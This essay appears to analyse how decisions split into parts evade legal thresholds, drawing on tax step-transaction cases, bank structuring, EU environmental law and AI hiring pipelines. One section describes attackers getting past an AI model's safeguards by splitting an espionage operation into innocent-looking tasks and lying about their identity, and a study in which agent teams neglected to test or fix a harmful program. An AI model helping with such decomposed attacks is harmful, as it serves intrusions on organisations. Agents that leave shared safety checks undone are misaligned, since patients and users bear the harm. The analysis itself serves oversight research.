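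The end result test is the broadest. A court joins steps if the parties intended them from the outset as parts of one plan to reach a particular result. The US Court of Claims used it in 1969 for Minute Maid's takeover of Tenco, which made coffee. Minute Maid bought Tenco's shares with cash, promissory notes and its own stock, and some months later merged Tenco into itself. The court treated the purchase and the merger as a single reorganisation. A former Tenco shareholder had asked for this treatment because it made part of the payment a lightly taxed dividend.

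The end result test requires a plan to reach the result, such as owning Tenco's coffee business outright, but not a plan to avoid tax. Both taxpayers and the IRS can rely on it.

### Three tests, one set of restaurants

The Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R.* (1982) shows how much can depend on the choice of test. Three businessmen, known as the Garb-Stern group, ran McDonald's restaurants in several states and no longer got on with the parent company. McDonald's wanted to buy them out. The group wanted cash, but McDonald's would pay only in its own stock, for accounting reasons.

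As a compromise, the group's companies merged into McDonald's on 1 April 1973 in return for 361,235 McDonald's shares. The group couldn't sell these shares to the public until McDonald's registered them, so McDonald's agreed to include them in a stock offering planned for June. Then a negative report pushed the share price from $60 to $52 in two weeks, and McDonald's postponed the offering. The group sold nearly all its shares in October, at more than $71 a share.

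If the April merger was treated separately, the group had only swapped one investment for another. There was no taxable sale, and McDonald's had to calculate depreciation on the restaurants from the group's old, lower costs. If the merger and the October sale were treated as one transaction, the group had exchanged its investment for cash, and McDonald's had bought the restaurants for about $29 million and could claim larger deductions. The difference in 1973 tax for its 27 subsidiaries was $566,403.

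So here the taxpayer wanted to join the steps and the IRS wanted to keep them apart. (Connecticut was in a similar position in *Teal*, when it asked the court to look only at the final promotions.) In the Tax Court's *McDonald's of Zion, 432, Ill., Inc. v. Commissioner* (1981), the IRS won, because no contract obliged the group to sell its shares. The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision. The three tests came out like this:

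| Test | Facts that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End result | The group meant to turn its restaurants into cash from the beginning | Join |
| Mutual interdependence | The group would not have accepted stock without the means to sell it | Join |
| Binding commitment | The group could have kept the shares | Separate, but the court declined to apply the test |

The appeals court thought that the binding commitment test was meant for cases like *Gordon*, where years pass between the steps, and wasn't needed when the gap was six months.

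The Tax Court's position was stronger than it may appear here, because the group bore the risk of a volatile stock for six months, as investors do. The stock fell to $52 in June before recovering to more than $71 by October. But the group hadn't chosen to wait, and nobody disputed that its members had meant to sell as soon as they could.

Treasury regulations have since replaced the rule on shareholders' continuing investment that the case applied, but the case is still a useful illustration of the tests. The Seventh Circuit conceded, quoting one of its earlier cases, that the tests are "notably abstruse". A doctrine that tax specialists find abstruse would be hard for a small software vendor to follow.

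### Steps that nobody took

A court that joins steps works with things that really happened. It can combine them or disregard one, but it generally won't add others.

In *Grove v. Commissioner* (1973), Philip Grove gave shares in his construction company to his old engineering college and kept the right to income from them for life. The college later sold the shares back to the company, invested the money and paid him the income. The IRS wanted to tax Grove as if the company had bought the shares from him and he had then given the college cash. The appeals court refused because Grove had given the college shares, the college was free to keep them, and the IRS's version assumed a payment to Grove that never happened.

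In *Esmark, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1988), Esmark wanted to dispose of its energy business, and Mobil wanted part of it. Instead of paying Esmark cash, Mobil bought Esmark's shares from the public and exchanged them with Esmark for that part of the business, which saved Esmark a large tax bill under the law at the time. The IRS argued that Esmark had really sold it for cash and used the cash to buy back its own shares. The Tax Court agreed that the economic result was the same, but rejected the IRS's argument because it invented new steps instead of combining the existing ones.

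*Esmark* shows that reaching the same result isn't enough by itself to treat separate steps as one. Two real routes led to that result, and Esmark took the cheaper one. Similarly, an employer that gives up its scoring model and has three recruiters read all 1,000 CVs may hire the same ten people, but it would be absurd to regulate the recruiters as if they were the model.

### Economic substance and Liberty Global

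Congress wrote a related doctrine, economic substance, into the tax code in 2010. Under section 7701(o), a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from its federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. The section defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. A taxpayer that fails either test loses the tax benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if it didn't adequately disclose the relevant facts. A reasonable excuse, such as a lawyer's opinion, is no defence to the penalty.

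The latest major ruling is *Liberty Global v. United States*, which the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided two to one on 21 April 2026. Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, used a mismatch between the starting dates of two rules in the 2017 tax reform, according to Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine*. It generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings through a multi-step restructuring named Project Soy and claimed a deduction for dividends from those earnings, as Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) explains. The court disallowed the deduction. The company lost a $110 million refund claim, Bloomberg Government reported in *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026).

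The judges disagreed mainly about when the doctrine applies. The statute covers transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant", and Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) identifies the role of "relevant" as the key difference between the majority and the dissent. Companies reorganise subsidiaries every day, and if courts could test any such step for a business purpose, ordinary tax planning would become risky. According to Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine*, the majority judged Project Soy as a whole, even though some of its steps were basic business transactions that courts normally leave alone. The majority considered the doctrine relevant at least where a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress didn't intend. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves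 Taxpayers with an Opinion* reports that the court also imposed a 40% penalty.

The ruling may be narrower than it looks. *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* (Federico and Marshall, 2026) says that Liberty Global made a concession about its reasons for the transactions that distinguishes its case from other recent ones. Davis Polk sees a tension between the ruling and a recent Tax Court opinion. Liberty Global asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would cause broad confusion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026).

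Covington advises taxpayers to define the scope of a transaction carefully, and a dispute over AI would probably also begin with scope. The vendor would say its product converts documents to text, which nobody regulates, while the regulator would call it the first step in rejecting 950 people.

### Cash deposits and peat bogs

Two laws outside tax deal with people who stay under a numerical threshold by dividing something up. They treat intent in opposite ways.

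American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must add up a customer's cash transactions on the same day if they know about them. To stop people from spreading deposits over several days or banks, Congress made it a crime, called structuring, to divide a transaction in order to evade the report, even if the money is legitimate.

Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 in blackjack losses. He arrived with $100,000 in cash, and the casino told him it would have to report a cash payment over $10,000. It then lent him a limousine and an employee to drive him to local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only "willful" violations, and the majority read this to mean that prosecutors had to prove he knew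 structuring (splitting transactions to avoid a report) was illegal, not just that he meant to avoid the report. Congress removed that requirement later that year. Prosecutors must still prove that the person knew about the reporting duty and divided the cash to evade it.

The intent requirement is meant to protect a shopkeeper who happens to deposit $9,000 every Friday. In practice, the IRS still seized the accounts of a number of small businesses with lawful income because their deposits looked suspicious, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. An intent rule for AI would have the opposite problem of missing deliberate evasion, because splitting a system into four modular software tools is much easier to explain innocently than making deposits just under $10,000 at several banks in one afternoon.

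Intent is irrelevant under EU environmental law. A 1985 directive required an assessment before the authorities approved projects likely to affect the environment significantly, and it let member states set thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland set them by size alone. New peat extraction, for example, needed an assessment only if it covered at least 50 hectares. Someone could therefore dig up 400 hectares of bog without an assessment by splitting the work into ten projects of 40 hectares.

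In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the Court of Justice held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion. A state that sets such thresholds must consider a project's nature and location as well as its size, and the cumulative effect of several projects, so that nobody can avoid the directive by splitting a project. The European Commission didn't have to show that any developer had split a project on purpose. The judges noted that Ireland had not assessed a single peat extraction project, even though extraction had become mechanised and much more intensive, and bogs of conservation value were disappearing.

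The Irish case is a closer model for AI than the banking law, because the damage to a bog doesn't depend on why the digging was split among ten groups. The European Commission's draft rule on split AI systems is likewise based on joint influence rather than motive. But an environmental authority has a large advantage, because developers have to ask it for permission and it can see the sites on a map.

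### The tests applied to a divided hiring decision

Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for AI firms that obey the letter of a law but defeat its purpose. The word comes from a 1979 British debate about tax, so the general parallel with tax is familiar. But no court seems to have applied the step-transaction tests to an AI system, so the results for the hiring example rest on analogy.

| Test | Question about the four-label system | Probable answer |
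|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Once the labels exist, must the ranking follow? | Yes if the software runs straight through, no if someone decides each time |
| Mutual interdependence | Would this employer have labelled these CVs without the ranking? | No |
| End result | Did the employer plan from the start to get a ranked list? | Yes |
| Economic substance | Does the split change anything apart from the employer's legal position, and did the employer want it for another reason? | Depends on the employer |

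The binding commitment test is too easy to avoid. No contract obliges the recruiter to ignore applicants with low totals. But if the software passes every label to the formula and sorts the list with nobody involved, the test is arguably met, because the ranking follows more reliably than it would from a contract, which people can break. An employer could then avoid the test by making the recruiter press a button to run the formula, even though she would press it every time. Similarly, the Garb-Stern group could have avoided the Tax Court's version by signing or not signing one extra clause.

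The mutual interdependence test works better, but its result depends on how a court frames the question. A tool that copies dates out of documents is useful for payroll, insurance and much else, so in general it isn't fruitless without a ranking. In *McDonald's*, however, the court considered what these particular sellers wanted rather than whether companies ever merge without selling the stock afterwards. A court taking that approach here would ask whether this employer would have run the tool on these 1,000 CVs if it hadn't meant to rank them, and it wouldn't have. But the same is true of every component, including the file server, so the test needs a second condition, such as whether the component's output could change where someone ranks.

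Under the end result test, the employer's reason for choosing a modular design doesn't matter. The purchase orders, the formula and the cut-off at about 70 points would show a plan to produce a ranked list. The test would cover both the employer who built four tools years ago for convenience and the one who split up a scoring model on a lawyer's advice. The two tools in the New York example, at 40% each, would count together as 80% of the decision.

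The doctrine is harder to apply to vendors. McDonald's and the Garb-Stern group negotiated the whole plan together, but a company that sells a labelling tool to 500 customers may not know about the formula one customer has written. It seems fair to treat the steps as one for the employer, who planned the result, and to hold a vendor responsible for the whole only if it sold its tool for that purpose.

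An economic substance test would treat the two employers differently even though their systems are identical. When the scores are simple sums, splitting the model does not change applicants' results. The employer with the older design can still point to cheaper testing and easier repairs. The other has only its lawyer's email, unless the lawyer first asked an engineer for a list of benefits. Two applicants with the same CV and the same score would then have different rights because of a document neither will see. This kind of test is better suited to deciding who pays a penalty than who must comply.

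The older cases also fit two other ways of dividing a decision. When a manager rejects every candidate marked red without looking at them, the review resembles Averill, which existed for six days and did nothing. The manager does click, but that isn't what a legislator would mean by human review. When a vendor's score decides the outcome and the employer only sends the email, the employer resembles the Millers, who held title to a building that their company had already agreed to sell. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the German credit score in SCHUFA, without relying on American tax law.

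*Grove* and *Esmark* suggest that a regulator should not invent steps that never happened. In the four-label system, the spreadsheet calculates a total score, so nobody has to imagine one. If a manager instead reads ten labels and forms an impression, there is no total, and the regulator shouldn't pretend that there was a hidden one with fixed weights. It could still find that the labels jointly influenced her, since they all exist and she read them.

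### Where the comparison with tax breaks down

Splitting an AI decision into subtasks resembles a step transaction in structure. In both, several steps with modest labels together produce a result that the law would treat differently if someone achieved it in a single step. The comparison is weaker on four other points.

Tax planners often create steps that have no use except to reduce tax. Averill, for example, had no staff, customers or business. A CV parser has an obvious job, and engineers would separate it from the scoring model even without AI law. Courts can sometimes infer a great deal from a pointless step, but a divided AI system rarely has one. Copying the economic substance rule, with its automatic penalty, would therefore be risky. A firm could owe 40% extra, or the AI equivalent, for a design that its engineers chose for good reasons but its lawyers failed to document.

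Another difference is that taxpayers file returns. Gregory and the Millers reported their gains, so the Commissioner knew about the money even though he disagreed with how they had labelled it. He could also demand records, and a taxpayer who disputes a tax bill generally has to prove it wrong. Employers usually file nothing about how they combine their software, and New York's experience suggests that a regulator who waits for complaints will miss most of what happens. From 2027, Colorado employers must give rejected applicants an explanation, which is perhaps the nearest thing to a return, although it goes to the applicant and not to the state.

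The remedy is different too. If a court joins a taxpayer's steps four years later, she pays the missing tax with interest, and the government is roughly where it should have been. The EU's high-risk duties, such as testing a system before anyone uses it, don't work retroactively. By the time a court decides that four labelling tools were one system, the vacancy that the applicant with 60 points applied for is gone. Tax law can rely on vague tests that courts apply afterwards, but an AI law of this kind needs a test that vendors can apply beforehand, even if it is less precise.

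The last difference is that Gregory's plan ran once, over six days, and its facts never changed afterwards, whereas a hiring system runs for every vacancy. Its role can change between runs even if the software stays the same. Its ranked list may serve as advice one month, when there are 40 applicants, and as a cut-off the next, when there are 1,000. Applied literally, the tests would treat the labels and the outcome as separate in the first month and as one decision in the second. Employers can't switch a compliance programme on and off every month, so a workable rule would have to classify the system by how the employer expects to use it, including on its busiest days.

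Repetition also makes it easier to prove how separate steps work in practice. The Tax Court had only one deal and some testimony from which to decide what the Garb-Stern group intended. A hiring system leaves a record for every applicant, so an investigator with access to the logs can count how often CVs ranked below fiftieth were opened. If only 11 of 12,000 were opened in a year, the employer's description of the ranking as advice is not very credible.

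## AI agents: harmful tasks divided into harmless-looking parts

A tax court knows all the steps before it decides whether to treat them as one, but the safety checks on an AI model often rely on less information. The company that runs the model trains it to refuse harmful requests and screens what people ask it to do. However, a check that covers one request at a time can let through every part of a task that it would block as a whole. People can split a harmful task into requests in the same way that they can split a decision into components to stay under a legal threshold.

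The problem matters more for AI agents because they routinely divide large tasks into parts. Dividing a task is therefore not in itself a sign of bad intent.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic is highly confident that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

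The attackers gave Claude small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, without telling it the overall purpose. They also lied about who they were, which Anthropic considers the key to getting Claude's help. The case therefore doesn't show how far dividing the tasks would have got them without the lie.

Anthropic's systems eventually detected the campaign from the series of tasks, because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its detection software and began building prototypes to spot autonomous attacks earlier. Earlier detection would help only to a degree, because several tasks must take place before anyone can recognise them as a series.

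This is Anthropic's own account, and the company can see only what people do with Claude. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the cyber cases, every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working. Anthropic picked the most notable cases for publication, so they aren't a measure of how common such operations are.

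### Teams of agents that check less

Dividing a task can also weaken checking when nobody is trying to evade oversight. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team's manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which couldn't message one another.

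One task was to build software for a consequential decision, whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who might have sepsis. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of them with sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. Because the program couldn't meet both goals, the agents had to decide how far it would miss each one.

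The teams gave up more safety than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's, which means they missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for the other two models.

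On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent or by testing a team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient records, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Users often want an agent to stay within its assigned module, but here that meant no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

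Across the five models, the single agent beat the team by an average of 24 points on the sepsis task. Once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. On this measure, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the result wasn't statistically significant.

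Even the 84% figure doesn't prove cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The AI model that labelled the transcripts also had access to the number of patients each program had missed, although it had to quote evidence for every label.

The researchers then tried several changes to the team. The table gives the average gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

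| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document, which the manager writes before dividing the work | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead could change files written by any agent, whereas the document seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious about its own module. Reviewing each module before accepting it did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

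These findings may not generalise far. All the models came from Anthropic, which also supported the research, and earlier work had already found a gap on both programming tasks. The teams' programs also cost less to run, so part of the reported loss of safety reflects a different trade-off between safety and low cost, which could not both be fully achieved. And the researchers divided the work of building a program, not the decisions the program makes.

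Still, if nobody runs the whole ranking on real applicants, four vendors that each sell a labelling tool are in much the same position as the eight coders. The study suggests that inspecting each part more closely may not fix this, and that someone needs both responsibility for the whole and the power to change it. The "single accountable deployer" that SIFMA proposed for Colorado would have the responsibility, but if that deployer is an employer that can't alter its vendors' models, it would have only part of the power.

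### Who can see the whole

An employer with a split hiring system can see all of it, because it bought the tools, wrote the formula and holds the results. A court or a regulator with the right powers can order it to disclose them. When someone divides a harmful task among AI agents, only the person who made the plan necessarily knows all of it. An AI provider sees only the requests that reach its own models, and requests spread over many accounts may look unrelated. If the requests are spread over several providers, there may be no one who sees them all and whom a court could order to disclose them.

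The same gap can arise in ordinary business. In a post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan (2026, a different Srinivasan) describes agents that split a user's request into subtasks and delegate them to other companies' agents. She argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent. The European Commission's draft would classify agents together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, but someone must first find out which agents took part.

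When a single provider handles all the requests, it may have better records than a regulator that oversees hiring. Anthropic mapped the espionage campaign in ten days, whereas New York's regulator has struggled to spot employers that don't disclose their hiring software. But a provider's records may not show why people made their requests, while an employer's scoring formula usually shows its purpose.

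Intent also matters more to a provider than to a hiring regulator, which can apply an aggregation rule whatever the employer's motive. A company testing its own network and a criminal breaking into it may make similar requests but differ in permission and purpose. Providers therefore have to consider intent, as American prosecutors do when someone splits up bank deposits, but they usually can't verify it. Agent teams are closer to the hiring case, because when nine agents fail to detect a patient's sepsis, the patient is harmed whether or not anyone intended it.

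### Privacy and false alarms

Treating an employer's tools as one system mainly creates paperwork for the employer and its vendors, since those tools already process the applicants' data. Linking requests to an AI model, however, requires examining people's conversations over time, and most of those people have done nothing wrong.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for patterns across ChatGPT messages to prevent violence. A message that seems harmless by itself can be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. Software flags possible problems, and trained staff then review the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, partly because automated systems can detect a warning sign without fully capturing intent or nuance. OpenAI limits the reviewers' access to user information, and users can appeal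 against a ban.

Looking at several requests together can reduce false alarms, but only if innocent people rarely make the same combination. Suppose a model has a million users, including 10 attackers who each make the same three requests. Each request also comes from 1% of the other users, independently of the other two requests. A system that flags everyone who makes the first request catches the 10 attackers and about 10,000 other people. If it flags only users who make all three, it catches the 10 attackers and about one other person.

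Now suppose 1,000 of the users are security professionals who make all three requests as part of their job. The second system flags them too, so only about 1% of the people it flags are attackers. These figures are invented, but the problem is real because security professionals are the people most likely to resemble attackers.

Anthropic's answer is to let some professionals apply for adjusted safeguards. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, mentions such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and notes that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. This approach seems sensible, but professionals must identify themselves, and the provider decides who counts as one.

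Combining records from several providers would help detect more divided tasks, but at a much greater risk to privacy, since it could give one body access to the private conversations of all their users. Anthropic takes a narrower approach, sharing information with authorities and other companies about operations it has already found, where it thinks this appropriate. This protects privacy better but can't reveal an operation that no single provider has noticed.

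### What providers' policies cover

Providers also try to make each of a model's responses safer without information about the user's other requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, asks the model to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Anthropic thinks treating responses as policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

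This approach should work for a piece that is dangerous in its own right, because Claude can refuse it even if only one sender in 1,000, or in a million, would misuse it. It helps less with a piece that thousands of people need for ordinary work, since refusing would deny help to all of them. Anthropic also considers it a fault for Claude to assume bad intent unnecessarily.

The companies' usage policies, which bind customers by contract, deal with a series of requests more directly. Anthropic's policy bars users from coordinating malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection, and from using another account to get around a ban. It also makes users responsible for what their agents do. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules, now that Claude does longer and more independent work. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in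 force since 20 November, forbid users from circumventing the company's safeguards and require approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models. Neither policy specifies how many requests the company will consider together, or over what period, perhaps because publishing these limits would help people stay under them.

Both policies also regulate consequential decisions. Under Anthropic's, if a customer uses Claude to screen, rank or reject job candidates, a qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the candidate must be told that AI was involved. But the policy has a familiar weakness because it exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not "the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation", as well as fixed formulas that Claude applies without judging the individual.

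An employer that used Claude for the four labels could argue that each label is internal analysis and that the ultimate recommendation comes from a spreadsheet. Anthropic could answer that labelling CVs for a ranked list is part of screening, which the policy names. The second reading seems better, but the policy has no rule for judging the labels together.

OpenAI's wording is harder to avoid. It bans automating high-stakes actions in employment and other sensitive areas without human review, and the ban covers decisions and "other steps" that materially affect a person's interests. An initial screen that leaves 950 CVs unread is surely such a step, even with interviews still to come, though a single label worth 10 points out of 100 may not be.

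OpenAI guards against splitting most thoroughly in its rule on training rival models. Customers may not use its models to "generate, prepare, select, or supply" training material for a competing model. The ban applies whether they do the work themselves, for another party or through someone acting for them, and even if they never train the model. OpenAI's stated reason is that training on its models' outputs can pass on their abilities without their safeguards, though the rule also protects its business. OpenAI has no similar rule for hiring, which would cover anyone who prepares or supplies labels used to reject an applicant without review.

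## Which legal definitions still apply after a system is split

Few laws on consequential decisions are worded as broadly as OpenAI's ban on training rival models. Laws on consequential decisions use six kinds of test, and tests applied to a single tool tend to stop working once an employer splits its system.

### Six tests and four versions of one hiring system

Consider an applicant who ranks below fiftieth out of 1,000, so nobody opens her CV. The employer could have produced that ranking in four ways:

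- One AI model scores everyone.
- The same model scores everyone, and a manager approves each rejection without reading the CV.
- Four AI tools label each CV, and a fixed formula adds up the points.
- One AI tool copies facts such as dates out of each CV, and a spreadsheet does all the evaluating.

The table shows whether each test would cover the system that rejected her. It leaves out additional provisions, such as the EU's ban on exempting systems that profile people.

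| Test | One model | One model, nominal review | Four labels and a formula | Copied facts and a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt task list | Covered | Covered | Partly | Not covered |
| "Solely automated" | Covered | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| One tool replaces or outweighs human judgement | Covered | Doubtful | Partly | Not covered |
| Material influence of one output | Covered | Covered | Doubtful | Doubtful |
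| Joint influence of all outputs | Covered | Covered | Covered | Doubtful |
| Every stage or outcome | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Two results for nominal review are doubtful because both depend on what the manager did. If the logs show 950 approvals in 20 minutes, both tests should cover the system. Without logs, she can claim she weighed everything, and nobody can easily contradict her.

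A law that exempts listed tasks still covers the skills and job history tools, because they evaluate the applicant, but probably not the other two tools. The employer would then have to test only two of the four labels and could ignore the ranking. The tool that copies dates is exempt at almost any point in the process. The European Commission requires a preparatory task to come before the assessment, but allows a narrow procedural task during it.

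Whether a system counts as replacing human judgement depends on how the law tests for it. New York's test, which compares weights, covers the experience tool at most. California's test would cover both split systems, because nobody with the power to change the result looked at this applicant.

Whether the four-label system has a material influence depends on which number counts as its output. The total clearly has one, but a label worth 10 points out of 100 might not. When AI only copies facts, the total is the only output that evaluates anyone, and ordinary software calculates it. Colorado's definition excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis, but it excludes databases and calculators unconditionally. An employer could therefore move its formula from a spreadsheet into a database query and claim the unconditional exclusion. A court should probably reject this, since software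 that ranks people does more than store and retrieve records, but the literal wording would support the employer.

The last doubtful result is for joint influence when AI only copies facts. A law that adds up the outputs of all software covers this system, but the EU's draft adds up only the outputs of AI systems, and there may be just one. The draft describes material influence as an effect on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, "whether human or automated", so a vendor can't argue that its tool influences nobody because only a spreadsheet reads the output. But a tool that copies dates correctly has little effect on the substance, because that effect comes from the formula.

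US discrimination law, the example in the last row, covers every version, although only after the harm is done.

### A measure of influence

Neither the EU nor Colorado defines "materially influence" numerically. A formal definition makes it easier to see what goes wrong when a regulator examines outputs one at a time.

Suppose a pipeline decides N cases, and let S be any set of its components. For each case x, D(x) is the actual decision. D_S(x) is the decision that would have followed if every component in S had returned a neutral baseline, such as the same mark for everyone, instead of its real output. The influence of S is the share of decisions that change:

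M(S) = (number of cases where D_S(x) differs from D(x)) / N

M is 0 if the components change nobody's result and 1 if they change everybody's.

Suppose an employer uses five tools to screen 1,000 applicants and rejects anyone flagged by any of them. Each tool flags 40 people, and no two tools flag the same person. The baseline is "no flag". Switching off any one tool would remove 40 rejections, so each tool has M = 0.04. Switching off all five would remove 200, so together they have M = 0.20. A law that ignored influence below 5% would exempt each of the five vendors, although their tools together led to the rejection of a fifth of the applicants.

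Redundant tools cause a worse failure. Suppose two tools each mark every CV "pass" or "fail" and always agree. The software rejects anyone with at least one "fail", and 950 of the 1,000 applicants get two. If the employer replaces either tool's output with the baseline, "pass", for everyone, the software still rejects the same 950 people because of the other tool's "fail" marks. Each tool therefore has M = 0, but the pair has M = 0.95 because replacing both outputs would change the result for all 950.

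A firm could also easily cause this failure on purpose by running a second copy of its scoring model. A regulator who tested each copy separately would find that neither had any influence. The regulator would find the same if the firm ranked people by the average of the two identical scores, because replacing one score with a constant leaves everyone in the same order.

In the example with five tools, a regulator could have found the joint influence by adding the results for the individual tools, but here that sum is zero. To find the influence of a set of tools in general, a regulator has to replace all of them at once.

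### The choice of baseline

"Neutral" can be defined in several ways, and the choice of definition can completely change the result. The table shows M for the two redundant tools under three baselines.

| Baseline | One tool replaced | Both tools replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone passes | 0% | 95% |
| Everyone fails | 5% | 5% |
| Each applicant gets the result of an applicant chosen at random | 4.75% on average | 9.5% on average |

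An employer that could pick its own baseline would choose "everyone fails" and report that its software changed only 5% of decisions. "Everyone passes" is a more natural baseline for an applicant who wants to know whether the software kept her out. But that baseline is unrealistic if the recruiter has time for only 50 CVs, because the other 950 applicants could not all have passed.

The random baseline keeps the number of successful applicants at 50, so it is the fairest of the three for a competition. The 9.5% looks small only because most applicants fail under any system. On average, 47.5 of the 50 places go to different people than under random selection, so the tools decide 95% of the places. A law that used M for hiring would work better if it counted places instead of decisions.

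For clerical tools, the best baseline is the correct answer. If a regulator replaces a CV parser's output with an accurate transcript, M measures only the decisions that the parser's mistakes changed. A parser that garbles two-column CVs might score 3%, and a good one close to zero. If she replaced the output with a blank page instead, the parser would seem to control every decision, and by the same test so would the file server. Using the correct answer would settle the argument about parsers in the EU's draft fairly well. It also assigns responsibility correctly when AI copies out dates, because the copying tool scores almost nothing and the employer's formula scores high.

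A regulator has to compare an evaluative label such as "several short stays" with an average or random label, because no correct label exists. Someone would still have to decide which tools are clerical, but that is easier than deciding whether a tool influences a decision, because the test is whether two careful people would produce the same output.

The result also depends on whose outputs the regulator replaces. The applicant with 60 points would rise to 80 if the experience tool alone gave her full marks, putting her above the fiftieth candidate, who has 70. Full marks for either skills or job history would only bring her level with that candidate, while full marks for both would put her ahead. But if the tools gave everyone full marks, the other totals would rise too, and her rank might not change. Replacing everyone's outputs suits a decision about whether a law applies, because it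 shows how the tool affects the competition. Replacing only hers shows what kept her out, which suits explaining the rejection to her.

### What joint measurement requires

The software part is straightforward for anyone who has the tools' outputs, the formula and the results. They don't need to see inside the models, because they are replacing the outputs, not rerunning the models. An employer could do it in an afternoon, but a vendor generally couldn't, because it has only its own tool's outputs.

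A regulator doesn't need to test every set of tools, of which there are 15 for four tools and 1,023 for ten. She can begin by replacing all the outputs together. If hardly anything changes, she can stop. If a lot changes, the law applies, and the smaller sets matter only for dividing responsibility among the vendors. To divide it, she could use the Shapley value from game theory, which means removing the tools one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each removal adds. This would assign 4 percentage points to each of the five screening tools and 47.5 to each of the two redundant tools, which seems right in both cases.

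The human part is much harder to measure because nobody can have a recruiter review the same CVs again with the labels hidden and her memory erased. An employer could hide the labels on a random half of the CVs, but comparing the two halves wouldn't determine M. If the recruiter advances 5% of applicants in each half, the labels may have had no effect, or they may have replaced every successful applicant with a different one, so M could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

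A better experiment gives the same CVs to several recruiters, only some of whom see the labels. If two recruiters without labels disagree about 8% of applicants, and a recruiter with labels disagrees with one without labels about 14%, the labels account for very roughly 6 percentage points of the disagreement. Few employers will run such an experiment for every vacancy. The employer in the running example wouldn't need to for the 950 unread applicants, because no recruiter looked at them.

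M is also limited as a legal test, because it can show whether a law about outcomes applies but can't replace a rule about human review. If an applicant lacks a licence that the job requires, a careful human would have rejected her too, so the software's influence on her result is zero. She may still want to know that no one read her application.

Colorado is the most likely place for a regulator to try something like this. The Colorado General Assembly allows the attorney general's rules on "materially influence" to include "objective indicators". The measured share of decisions that change when outputs are replaced would be such an indicator, if the rules also specified the baseline and required employers to replace all the outputs together.

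### Adding up small influences

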